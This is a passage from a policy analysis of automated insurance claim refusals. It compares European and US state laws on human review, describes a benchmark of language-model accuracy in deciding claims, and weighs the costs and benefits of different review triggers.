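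GDV argues that the GDPR's exceptions are little help. German data protection authorities do not consider automation "necessary" for a contract that staff could carry out by hand. They accept consent only if the customer could have chosen a human decision from the start. The contract exception also does not apply when the claimant has no contract with the insurer, as with the courier and the other driver's insurer. GDV wants the law to permit automated decisions in all these situations if the insurer is open about them and the claimant has a right to human review.

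The hospital example is persuasive because the certificate settles the matter and the sum is small, but GDV's proposal would cover far more, including disputed injuries. A simpler solution for the example is to pay the ten undisputed days at once and have a person review the eleventh.

The German government had meanwhile proposed deleting the exception for granted requests. It reasoned that Article 22 protects people only against harmful decisions, so automatic approvals don't need an exception. GDV found this reading reasonable but wanted to keep the exception until the EU's Court of Justice settled the point, because several legal commentators argue that even an automatic approval needs a legal basis.

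### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave a bank a poor score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the score worked, SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22, if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract.

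The court wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted, the applicant would have rights against the bank but not against the agency, even though only the agency could explain the score.

Insurers also buy scores. Suppose a vendor rates the courier's claim on her own car policy at 80 out of 100 for fraud risk, and her insurer refuses nearly every claim above 75. The vendor's score would probably count as a decision, even if an employee signs the refusal. The score probably would not count as one if staff investigate each flagged claim and pay most of them. The court did not say what percentage of claims an insurer must decide in line with the score, so the cases in between are uncertain. The court's wording also fits the courier's own insurer better than the other driver's insurer, because she has a contract only with her own.

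The ruling matters for triage because the test is how much influence a score has, not who signs the decision. A score that only determines which adjuster gets the file is unlikely to qualify, but one that routinely leads to months without payment might, though the court hasn't decided such a case.

The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on oversight, but they mostly don't cover private claims handling. Its list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not deciding claims. The list also includes public authorities' use of AI to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits, and the act's preamble mentions protection after industrial accidents. A public accident insurer could therefore have to assign trained overseers with the authority to intervene, while a private car insurer using similar software would not.

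### State laws of 2025 and 2026

US states have passed most of the recent laws on this subject, and nearly all of them apply to health insurance. The table draws on the Kansas researchers' work and on RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). Downcoding means paying a bill as if the doctor had provided a cheaper service.

| State and law | Passed or in effect | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona HB 2175 | Passed 2025 | A health care provider must independently review a claim or request before refusal |
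| Maryland HB 820 | Passed 2025 | AI must take account of the patient's own clinical information |
| Nebraska LB 77 | Passed 2025 | AI cannot be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care |
| Texas SB 815 | Passed 2025 | AI cannot make adverse decisions on medical necessity |
| Maryland HB 1563 | 1 June 2026 | Insurers report adverse decisions every quarter |
| Washington SB 5395 | 11 June 2026 | Algorithms may approve requests but not refuse care without human review |
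| Indiana HB 1271 | 1 July 2026 | AI cannot be the sole basis for downcoding |
| Iowa HF 2635 | 1 July 2026 | AI may do the initial review, but a qualified reviewer makes the final decision |
| Alabama SB 63 | 1 October 2026 | Decisions must reflect the patient's history, and insurers must disclose AI use |
| Colorado HB 1139 | 1 January 2027 | A qualified professional must review refusals before they go out |
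| Georgia SB 444 | 1 January 2027 | A licensed provider must review and approve refusals |
| Utah SB 319 | 1 January 2027 | Refusals need a reviewer's independent medical judgment, and insurers publish refusal rates |
| Illinois SB 3114 | 1 January 2028 | A person must review every downcoding decision |

The Indiana and Illinois laws cover reduced payments, which most of the other laws don't. Maryland's reporting law lets the insurance commissioner investigate significant increases in refusals. This could reveal a jump like the one in UnitedHealthcare's refusals of nursing home care, but only if the reports list that care separately.

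In KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials*, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz criticizes most of the state legislation he has seen for requiring a person to sign off on the software's proposal without specifying what that involves. Arizona and Utah at least call for independent review or judgment.

### Who falls outside the state laws

State laws don't cover many patients because ERISA overrides state laws that relate to private employers' benefit plans. States can still regulate insurance, but ERISA prevents them from treating a self-funded plan as an insurer. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) concludes that ERISA would probably block state AI laws on claims review for these plans.

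Two neighbours in Seattle can have identical cards from the same insurer, yet Washington's rule on refusals may cover only one of them. The rule applies if a neighbour's employer bought a policy, but probably doesn't if the employer pays claims itself and hires the insurer only to process them.

ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of health claims, but KFF notes that no guidance or regulation has yet explained what this means for AI. ERISA does not cover workers' compensation, so states are free to regulate it.

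Medicare Advantage has its own federal rules. Since January 2024, insurers have had to decide medical necessity "based on the circumstances of each specific individual", and a physician or other professional with suitable expertise must review any refusal based on medical necessity. The rule took effect too late to help Frances Walter, Dolores Millam and Gene Lokken. A high share of contested naviHealth refusals were reversed in June 2024, which suggests that patients still received weak refusals after the rule took effect.

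Medicare's regulator proposed further rules on fairness in November 2024 but left them out of the final version in April 2025. Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, requires "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make managed-care refusals. This requirement does not mention AI.

Congress could also override the states. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the administration later asked Congress to override "cumbersome" ones. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that executive orders cannot override state laws this way. The administration's plan would preserve general state laws against fraud and consumer harm, so it is unclear whether a rule about doctors' role in refusals would survive.

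### What covers injured workers

Most of these laws do not cover workers' compensation. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) amends the state's health and insurance codes, not the labor code that governs workers' compensation. Illinois expressly excludes workers' compensation from its downcoding law.

California workers have an older protection in the labor code. Only a licensed physician who is competent in the medical issues may refuse or modify treatment because they consider it unnecessary, whether or not the insurer uses software. But this rule covers only treatment, so an adjuster or a program could still decide that the injury did not happen at work, or calculate the wrong weekly benefit.

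Texas's SB 815 probably applies to injured workers as well. It regulates the companies and staff who carry out utilization review, and the chapter of the Texas Insurance Code that governs them generally covers medical benefits in workers' compensation. But the state's workers' compensation statute prevails if it conflicts with that chapter, so SB 815 may not apply. Where it does, it is stricter than a ban on using AI as the sole basis for a decision. Payers may use AI only for administrative support and fraud detection, though a fraud flag could still delay a worker's payments.

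Germany's exception for insurance contracts does not cover work injuries either, because public accident insurers handle those under social law. Germany's social code lets these insurers issue fully automated decisions if nothing about the case requires an official to handle it individually. They must also consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated process would miss. This test for when an official should step in is sensible in principle, but it depends on someone recognising that a case is unusual before the software decides it.

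### Florida's HB 527

Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026), which failed, came closest to covering every kind of claim. It would have applied to workers' compensation, health maintenance organizations and most other insurance. It would have covered any reduction in a payment and refusals for any reason, including disputes over whether work caused an injury.

A "qualified human professional" would have had to make each of these decisions. The bill defines this as someone with legal authority to adjust or deny the particular claim, so the reviewer needs authority but not medical training. If AI had assisted with the claim, the reviewer would have had to do three things before refusing or reducing it:

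- analyse the facts and the policy terms independently of the AI
- check the accuracy of the AI's output
- determine that the claim was not payable or that the payment should be lower.

This is the most specific description of a reviewer's duties among the texts compared here. It leaves open whether the reviewer may see the software's answer first, which could anchor the reviewer's judgment. It also sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload.

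The record-keeping rules might have made up for some of this. Insurers would have had to record who made each decision, when, and on what basis, including anything the AI contributed. An examiner who found that one person had refused 50 claims within ten seconds would have had good evidence that nobody had analysed the facts. The claimant would have received contact details and an identifier instead of the reviewer's name, and a statement that AI was not the sole basis for the decision.

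An earlier version of the bill also covered "algorithms", meaning clearly specified mathematical procedures, according to the staff analysis in the Florida House of Representatives' *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026). The final text dropped the word. It would still have required a person to decide every refusal, but that person would have had to analyse the claim independently only if an AI or machine learning system had assisted. An insurer with a fixed list like Cigna's could have argued that its list was neither.

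Hillary Cassel, the bill's sponsor and a lawyer who represents policyholders, told a House subcommittee that no Floridian should have a claim denied "based solely on an automated output" (Saunders, 2025, *Florida House panel approves insurance AI restriction proposal*). Groups representing hospitals and doctors, who submit claims themselves, supported the bill. Cassel also cited reports that most of UnitedHealthcare's AI refusals were wrong (Insurance Journal, 2025). If those reports refer to the 90% figure from the *Lokken* lawsuit, they are weak evidence, because that figure covers only refusals that patients contested. The stronger argument for the bill is that a claimant often can't tell whether anyone looked at her claim.

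Insurers' groups replied that the bill could slow claims down, that existing law already requires fair handling, and that AI can reduce errors. Associated Industries of Florida, a business lobby, added in its *Daily Legislative Brief from March 4, 2026* (2026) that the extra paperwork and manual review could raise costs for businesses. The state's insurance commissioner, Michael Yaworsky, wanted disclosure, audits and someone at each company who understands the system, but left it to lawmakers to decide whether to require human decisions.

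The objection about speed has limited force because the bill did not apply to approvals, so insurers could still have paid valid claims in seconds. Refusals and reductions would have taken longer, and even small corrections such as GDV's eleventh hospital day would have needed a person. AI may well reduce errors, but that is a reason to let it assist, which the bill allowed. House staff could not estimate the cost, so neither side had good figures.

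The penalties for compensation insurers were modest. Fines for violations that were not willful were limited to $2,500 each and $10,000 in total for violations arising from the same action. For willful violations, the limits were $20,000 each and $100,000 in total. Suppose an insurer refused 1,000 bills of $100 each without proper review. If the state treated this as one action that was not willful, the insurer could save $100,000 and pay at most $10,000 in fines.

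The House passed the bill 108 to 0 on 5 March 2026, but it died in the Senate Rules Committee on 13 March (Florida Senate, *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*, 2026). A similar Senate bill died in another committee the same day. The issue may return, since the new House speaker, Sam Garrison, has urged members to treat the dangers of AI as urgent (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term*, 2026).

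### How far the texts reach

Software can harm a claimant in ways other than an adverse decision, so the table also compares how the five texts deal with reductions, delay and triage.

| Text | Does it define adequate review? | Reductions | Delay | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida HB 527 | Largely, through three duties | Yes | No | No |
| California SB 1120 | Partly, by listing what to consider | Less treatment, but not lower prices | Yes | Unclear |
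| Washington SB 5395 | Partly, with a similar list | Less treatment, before care only | Yes, with deadlines | Unclear |
| GDPR Article 22 | Only in regulators' guidance | If the effect is significant | Only if it amounts to a significant decision | If the score largely settles the outcome |
| UK act of 2025 | Only that involvement must be "meaningful" | If the effect is significant | Only if it amounts to a significant decision | Unclear |

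The entries on triage for California and Washington depend on the word "delay". Software that approves easy requests and holds the rest for a nurse delays the requests it holds. California's SB 1120 bars software from delaying care on grounds of medical necessity, so read literally, it could prohibit this kind of triage. Regulators are unlikely to read it so strictly, since the law also sets conditions for using such tools. Washington avoids most of the problem by prohibiting AI only as the "sole means" of delay.

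None of the five would clearly have helped the courier in icare's lightest segment, because she had no refusal, reduction or held request for a person to review. Her best argument under the European rules would be that the triage score largely determined how the insurer treated her, but no court appears to have extended *SCHUFA* that far.

Even HB 527 would have been hard to apply to Colossus, because it covers decisions to "reduce a claim payment", and an insurer making a first offer for pain and suffering can say that it hasn't reduced anything.

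### Oversight without a required reviewer

State insurance regulators address these gaps with guidance that is broader but weaker than the refusal laws. The NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in 2023, and KFF counted at least 25 states with guidance based on it by early April 2026. The bulletin covers all state-regulated insurance and every stage from pricing to claims and fraud detection, so it can apply to triage and settlement software that the refusal laws don't cover.

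Under the bulletin, each insurer should run a written programme for governing its AI. The programme should include testing, audits, checks for unfair discrimination and control of outside vendors (Leong and Kumarasamy, 2025, *Insurers Face New Rules as AI Enters the Claims Process*). High-stakes uses such as refusals need stricter controls than back-office tools. Regulators can ask for the results. But the bulletin is not binding in itself, and it does not require a person to decide any particular claim.

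Colorado's binding law on discrimination, SB 21-169 of 2021, applies to "any insurance practice" and includes algorithms that only inform a human decision. An insurer therefore can't avoid it by showing that an adjuster made the final decision, which is State Farm's position in *Huskey*. But the law concerns algorithms that use outside consumer data, and Colorado has introduced the detailed rules one line of insurance at a time.

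States have had little time to enforce their newest laws, and four of those in the table above don't take effect until 2027 or 2028. The enforcement case that KFF describes relied on ERISA instead. The US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of automatically refusing claims in bulk without assessing medical necessity in each one, even though the plans required that assessment. The administrator settled and agreed to a fund for members whose claims it had wrongly refused. The allegations did not necessarily involve AI, so the department could act without proving what kind of software the company used.

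## When an automated decision should trigger human review

Most recent US laws on this subject allow only a clinician to deny medical treatment, and they do not cover most other automated decisions. Whether legislators chose the right trigger depends largely on how often the software is wrong and how many of its errors a reviewer would correct. But some people argue that an insurer owes claimants a person's attention even when the software is right.

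### How accurately language models decide claims

The simplest argument for review is that a person can correct the software's mistakes. *InsClaimBench* (2026), by researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities, shows how many mistakes a large language model may make when it decides the whole claim.

Claims experts and language models broke policy terms and insurance law down into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the event happened during the insurance period. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, then used the questions to write 3,780 fictional claim files for car, property and health insurance. The files form 375 families, each with a base case and variants in which selected facts change. Experts wrote formulas that convert the answers into the correct decision and payment for each file.

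Six models judged all the files. Four claims experts judged about a tenth of the families without seeing the correct answers.

| Share correct | Six models | Claims experts |
|---|---|---|
| Individual rules | 87–95% | 94% |
| Every rule in the claim | 15–37% | 92% |
| Decision to pay or refuse | 74–80% | 97% |
| Decision and amount | 48–73% | 96% (amount only) |

A claim involves about 23 rules on average. The best model answered 95.5% of individual rules correctly, so if its mistakes were unrelated, it would get all 23 right about 35% of the time (0.955²³). It actually did so 37% of the time. In 48% of the files, it reached the right decision despite getting at least one rule wrong. But a wrong reason can still harm a claimant, because the stated reason may determine whether a judge or a doctor hears the dispute.

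All six models were least accurate when judging what happened and what caused the loss, getting 70–76% of these judgements right. Questions of cause decide many workers' compensation disputes, though the benchmark contains no workers' compensation claims. When a change in the facts called for a different answer on eligibility, cause or coverage, models that had judged the original case correctly got the changed case wrong 29–40% of the time. An insurer could see similar errors when a claimant sends a new medical report.

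Real files may be harder than these fictional ones because they contain missing and contradictory documents. But the six models did not include the strongest available by late 2026, which would probably do better. The experts' 97% may also overstate how well human adjusters do, because the researchers gave the experts the relevant rules and paid them the equivalent of 35 days' work, advantages that an adjuster with a hundred open files doesn't have.

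As with fraud flags, overall accuracy doesn't show how often a refusal is wrong. Suppose a model decides 80% of valid claims and 80% of invalid ones correctly. If 500 of 1,000 claims are valid, it wrongly refuses 100 valid claims and rightly refuses 400 invalid ones, so 20% of its refusals are wrong. If 900 are valid, it wrongly refuses 180 and rightly refuses 80, so 69% of its refusals are wrong. It would therefore be a bad idea to let such a model refuse claims in a scheme that accepts nearly everyone, like ACC's.

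That is a strong argument for checking refusals, but only if the people who check them find the errors.

### Responsibility and vulnerable claimants

Requiring a reviewer also makes someone responsible for the refusal. The claimant can ask the reviewer for reasons, and a regulator or judge can ask what the reviewer examined. But the requirement may protect the insurer more than the claimant, because if a person had to review every refusal, every insurer could use State Farm's defence in *Huskey*. Legislators could limit this problem by requiring insurers to log each review.

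Another argument for human review is that injured and ill people are badly placed to correct an insurer's mistakes. Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, points out that patients who appeal can wait months or years for a final decision, according to The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care*. Oliva also warns that Medicare Advantage insurers could use predictive models to identify expensive patients who are unlikely to survive a long appeal. Human review before a refusal helps these patients without requiring them to appeal.

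However, the same people lose the most from waiting. In a 2024 survey that Oliva cites, 82% of doctors said delayed care can lead patients to abandon treatment. Requiring review without setting a deadline could harm the people the review is meant to protect. One solution is to approve urgent treatment automatically if nobody has reviewed the request by the deadline, so that the insurer bears the cost of the delay.

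### Schwarcz's proposal

Schwarcz argues that refusing a claim without human review injures the policyholder even if the refusal is correct. The insurer offends her dignity by judging her without seeing her and implying that her loss doesn't merit anyone's attention. It also denies her a voice, since uploading documents to a portal is different from explaining her circumstances to someone who can respond. And it damages its relationship with her, because it sold her a promise of protection and then answered with an automated process when she was most vulnerable. Secrecy makes these injuries worse, because she often can't find out whether anyone looked at her claim.

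Schwarcz considers the possible objection that many people now feel understood by chatbots, and answers that someone who confides in a chatbot keeps authority over her own life, while an insurer deciding her claim has power over what she will receive.

Schwarcz proposes changing bad-faith law, which in most states requires the policyholder to show that the insurer reached the wrong result. Courts would give much more weight to the insurer's process and would treat a heavily automated refusal without meaningful human review as powerful evidence of bad faith. Some states might let policyholders sue even over a correct refusal, as Washington does for bad-faith investigations. Others might treat the lack of review as initial evidence that the insurer was reckless.

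In a state that adopted the stronger version, the courier with the lapsed disability policy could sue even if she had spent nothing on a specialist's report. The court would then have to decide how much money to award her for being refused without a chance to be heard, which would be difficult.

Schwarcz argues that the freedom to buy from another insurer doesn't adequately protect customers who dislike automated refusals, because people know little about claims handling when they buy a policy and find it hard to imagine a future claim. Each insurer also bears only part of the damage when its refusals weaken trust in insurance generally. Schwarcz accepts that the proposal could raise premiums, partly by making class actions easier, since how an insurer routes its claims is the same question for everyone whose file went through the same system. But Schwarcz considers fairer treatment worth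 some extra cost, and notes that no insurer seems to advertise cheaper policies in return for fully automated decisions.

Adequate review is harder to define because, as Schwarcz admits, it depends on how the reviewer thinks, which no rule can regulate directly. A minimum review time encourages reviewers to watch the clock, and a reviewer can open a file without reading it. Generative AI could also write the reviewer's notes. Schwarcz expects courts to condemn extreme cases first and work out the rest gradually. The blog Property Insurance Coverage Law suggests questions whose answers would be easier to check, such as whether the insurer expected supervisors to follow the software and whether the adjuster had real authority to disagree.

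The proposal would also fail to protect many of the people in the clearest cases of automated refusal. State bad-faith law generally doesn't apply to the employer health plans that cover more than 150 million Americans, so Schwarcz wants federal action for those plans. Bad-faith law rarely helps injured workers either, so state legislators would have to add a similar duty to workers' compensation law.

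### How people judge automated refusals

Schwarcz relies on research into courts, workplaces and the police showing that people care about fair treatment as well as the result. Research findings on automated decisions are more mixed, and very little of that research concerns insurance.

Some of the best support comes from hiring. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. Job seekers were 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system if it involved a person. Cutting wrongful rejections of qualified applicants from 30% to 10% had about the same effect. The option of having a person reconsider a rejection added 16 points, and this effect was no larger when the system made more mistakes.

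If job seekers valued reconsideration only for correcting errors, they should have valued it more when the system made more errors. But they may have doubted that reconsideration would work in a system that was often wrong. Even the most accurate system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, so the experiment can't show whether people want a hearing when the software is always right.

Other experiments suggest that people mind an automated refusal less than Schwarcz supposes. *For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) reports six experiments with 2,794 participants, who considered an unfavourable workplace decision fairer when it came from AI than from a person, partly because AI seemed unemotional. The difference faded when the researchers reminded participants that AI can be biased. *Thumbs Up or Down*, by Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, found in ten studies that customers were less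 pleased with good news from an algorithm than from a person, but the difference shrank when the news was bad. According to Penn Today, customers were equally unhappy with bad news from either source. If only customers' feelings mattered, these results would support having people approve claims and software refuse them.

A refusal can still do harm when people accept it more readily from a machine. *Bad News?* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, 2022) suggests that AI may partly bypass people's resistance to unfavourable treatment. A claimant who trusts a wrong refusal because the machine seems impartial is less likely to appeal. This strengthens the case for checking refusals, even though it weakens the claim that people feel hurt by them.

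Some of the disagreement probably comes from the type of decision. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes an experiment in which people considered algorithms about as fair as humans at mechanical tasks such as scheduling, but less fair at tasks such as hiring. Applying a fee schedule resembles the mechanical tasks, while judging whether the courier can lift parcels is more like hiring. Choi and Chao's experiments also gave the decision-maker all the information it needed, so they didn't test whether people resent having no chance to explain themselves.

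An explanation may provide much of what people want from a human decision-maker. Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected by an AI?*, gave 921 people imaginary job rejections and asked how fair the process was. AI rejections received an average rating of 1.70 without an explanation and 2.10 with one, while rejections by a person received 2.12 and 2.32. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that AI could write individual explanations much more cheaply than staff. But the explanation would have to give the real reason, and the models in *InsClaimBench* often reached the right decision while misjudging a rule.

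Insurance customers also say they want people involved. In a March 2026 poll of 2,000 UK adults for the consultancy KPMG (2026), 64% thought claims should be handled mainly by people, while 36% would accept full automation in return for lower premiums. About two-thirds of 18- to 24-year-olds would pay more for more human involvement, compared with 31% of people over 65. The published results don't include how much more they would pay. The results also cover claims in general, so they don't show whether people want a person to decide refusals or just want someone to call.

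Having a person manage a claim does not guarantee fair treatment. In *Differences in perceived fairness and health outcomes in two injury compensation systems*, 64 of 79 injured people in Victoria said their claims manager explained the procedure, compared with 33 of 96 in New South Wales. The New South Wales group was in poorer health, which may have affected their answers. Another Australian study, *Injured worker experiences of insurance claim processes and return to work*, found a strong link between workers' experience of the claims process and whether they were back at work. But it could not show whether one caused the other, because people in worse health may both find the process harder and recover more slowly.

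The evidence therefore supports giving claimants a true explanation and someone to talk to more strongly than it supports Schwarcz's view that refusing a claim without hearing the claimant always harms them. The evidence for that view is especially weak when the refusal depends on a plain fact, such as a lapsed policy.

### The case against a general duty

Requiring a person to review every refusal and reduction would be expensive. Medicare Advantage insurers refused about 3.4 million of 46 million requests in full or in part in 2022. If a careful review cost $60, an invented figure, reviewing all the refusals would cost about $200 million, which is only about $4.40 for each request received. But many car and home claims involve small corrections, and reviewing one of those can cost more than the correction is worth.

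Requiring review of trivial decisions can also delay claims that need review more. Suppose a team can examine 100 files a day and receives 90 difficult ones. If a new law requires it to review 30 trivial reductions a day as well, the backlog will grow by 20 files a day, and some of the people waiting will need treatment.

Reviewers are inconsistent too. The paired experts in *InsClaimBench* disagreed on almost 9% of their yes-or-no judgements even when they had the same file and rules, so a claimant's result would depend partly on who reviewed her file. A reviewer may also reject a correct output. Schwarcz cites a review of many experiments which found that people working with AI often do worse than AI alone.

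The most serious danger of human review is false reassurance. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 292 people chose between a prediction from an algorithm and one from an equally accurate person. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and 7 percentage points more often if they could adjust its recommendation. But they were less likely to adjust the least accurate recommendations, and letting them intervene made the final decisions less accurate. An insurer could make the same mistake by automating more refusals in the belief that a reviewer will catch the errors.

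The public may not notice when a human reviewer cannot help them. Wang and colleagues included one hiring system in which a person saw every application with the AI's suggestion, and another in which a person saw only the applicants the AI had passed. In the second system, the reviewer could not rescue an applicant the AI had wrongly rejected, yet job seekers preferred the first system by only 3 percentage points.

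### Weighing an error against the cost of finding it

These costs don't rule out review, but they do suggest limiting it to refusals where it is likely to do more good than harm. Leaving fairness aside, reviewing a refusal is worthwhile when

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·M

The left side is the expected benefit of review, where p is the chance that the refusal is wrong, d is the chance that review corrects a wrong refusal, and L is the loss if a wrong refusal stands. On the right side, c is the cost of the review and the delay, f is the chance that the reviewer reverses a correct refusal, and M is the cost of that mistake.

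Suppose, using invented numbers, that p is 0.1, d is 0.5, L and M are both $5,000, c is $60 and f is 0.02. The benefit is 0.1 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $250, and the cost is $60 + 0.9 × 0.02 × $5,000 = $150, so the insurer should review the refusal. If the other numbers stay the same, review stops being worthwhile when d falls below 0.3, when p falls below about 0.06, or when L and M stay equal and fall below $1,875.

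The quality of the review therefore matters as much as the error rate. An insurer can estimate d by planting errors. In the earlier comparison of two insurers, d was 0.8 at one and 0.1 at the other. With the other numbers unchanged, the benefit of review would be $400 at the first and $50 at the second, and the cost would be $150 at both. The second insurer should improve its reviews before it does more of them.

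The loss from a wrong refusal, L, can far exceed the bill. Refusing a $500 scan could leave the warehouse worker with permanent nerve damage, so L should include the chance and cost of that injury. For a small bill with no further consequences, individual review may never be worthwhile. Cigna's nerve-test refusals averaged about $135, so a $60 review would pay for itself only if it corrected more than 44% of them.

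Checking the rule may be better than reviewing every refusal. Cigna expected 17,800 nerve-test refusals a year, and reviewing them all at $60 each would cost about $1.07 million. Reviewing a random sample of 400 would cost $24,000 and could show whether the rule was wrong.

An insurer would not apply this formula voluntarily, because the claimant bears most of L and correcting a wrongful refusal costs the insurer money. The formula is therefore more useful to a legislator or regulator deciding when to require review.

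Fairness can change the answer when the benefit and cost of a review are close. If d were 0.2, the benefit would be $100 and the cost $150. Anyone who thought a proper hearing was worth more than $50 to the claimant, whatever the outcome, would still want the review. A quick sign-off would not provide that value, because nobody would have listened to her.

### Comparing triggers

Legislators and insurers can't measure p, d and L separately for every refusal, so they need a simpler trigger.

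| Trigger | Errors it misses | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Every adverse decision | Neglected claims and low first offers | Insurer |
| Low model confidence | Confident mistakes, including faulty rules | Insurer |
| High stakes | Small errors repeated across many claims | Insurer |
| Claimant's request | Errors that claimants don't notice or can't contest | Claimant |
| Random sample | Most errors outside the sample | Insurer or regulator |
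| Fresh look before mediation or a hearing | Errors that nobody disputes | Claimant, by contesting the decision |

Reviewing every adverse decision protects people who would never appeal. The software vendor Anterior requires this review in its prior authorization system, which can only approve a request or escalate it to a person, according to *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026). Anterior tests the system by comparing its outputs with the decisions of nurses who used the same documents. That comparison can't reveal an error caused by a missing document, because the nurses didn't have it either. Mello and colleagues would require insurers to attest that a clinician assesses complex requests without seeing an AI-written summary or a recommended refusal. They acknowledge that this saves less time.

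A confidence trigger is cheaper, but it works only if the software's confidence is low where it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a model assigns at least 99% confidence to 9,000 of 10,000 refusals, but only 95% of those 9,000 are right. If staff review only the other 1,000, 450 wrong refusals go unreviewed. A hand-written rule such as Michigan's wage averaging has no confidence score. A sensible minimum is to send rare cases to staff whatever the score, as ACC does with rare diagnoses.

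High stakes are a better trigger for review, provided the insurer doesn't measure them only by the size of the bill. The trigger should include any decision that could interrupt treatment, stop someone's wages or accuse them of fraud. This trigger would still miss deductions like the one in Clippinger's valuation, which cost each owner hundreds of dollars at most but applied to about 90,000 people.

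A claimant's request should be enough to trigger review, because she may know something that isn't in the file. But few people use a right to request review, and a claimant may not know that software was involved, since Mello and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of health insurers tell doctors and hospitals when they have used AI.

Random sampling does little for most claimants, because reviewing 400 of 10,000 refusals can correct at most 4% of the errors on average. But it can show how common errors are. If 40 of the 400 are wrong, the error rate across all 10,000 is probably between 7% and 13%. Sampling is also the only trigger in the table that can reveal errors the other triggers miss, if the sample includes accepted claims and claims still waiting in a light triage segment.

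A new review before mediation or a hearing comes late, but it can stop an early error from affecting the settlement. The reviewer should read the file, including new evidence, and record a decision or figure before seeing the software's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which wrong AI advice distorted people's judgements of fictional defendants, particularly when they saw the advice first. In the courier's injury claim, a new reviewer could find the doctor's note that nobody had entered into Colossus and raise the $3,500 offer before mediation. Relatively few disputes get this far, so the insurer can examine each one thoroughly.

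The most practical arrangement is to have a person review every high-stakes refusal before it is issued, review a sample of the other decisions, and take a fresh look at disputes that continue. Claimants could request review of any other decision. Workers in a light triage segment would also need a review when they miss their recovery date, since they may have no refusal to contest.

### Audits, external review and penalties

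Regulators could also try to prevent errors without requiring a person to review each case. Oliva proposes that insurers' coverage software should pass a safety review before use and be monitored afterwards, much as the US Food and Drug Administration requires for some medical software. A review before launch could catch a faulty rule before it affected anyone. But it could not show whether an insurer would later treat an estimate like nH Predict's as a limit, so monitoring would have to cover how staff use the software. That may be a lot of work, since one large insurer has 1,000 AI tools, according to Mello and colleagues.

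An audit also gives the claimant nothing she can use herself. This may be why the job seekers in Wang and colleagues' study valued an independent bias audit least, at 7 percentage points. If an audit finds a serious error, the insurer should have to reopen the affected claims, as Michigan's agency did with its fraud findings.

Independent external review protects an individual better than an audit does, but it usually starts only after a refusal. Even where referral is automatic, as in Medicare Advantage, the patient or her doctor has to make the first appeal, so external review works best as a second check.

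Penalties for wrongful refusals would let insurers decide whether to improve the software, hire better reviewers or pay small doubtful claims, but the penalties would have to be large because most wrongful refusals go undetected. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 claims worth $5,000 each, and one claimant in ten gets the refusal reversed. The insurer pays $500,000 and keeps $4.5 million. The penalty would have to be $45,000 per reversed refusal to remove that gain. California's 25% penalty in workers' compensation would be at most $1,250 on a $5,000 benefit.

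A regulator could examine a random sample of decisions, estimate the insurer's total number of errors, and charge a penalty for each one. The penalty per error could be much lower because it would not depend on claimants noticing the mistake. This would suit small reductions, where individual review can cost more than the claim. It would be a poor substitute for review when someone needs urgent treatment, because a later fine can't undo permanent nerve damage.
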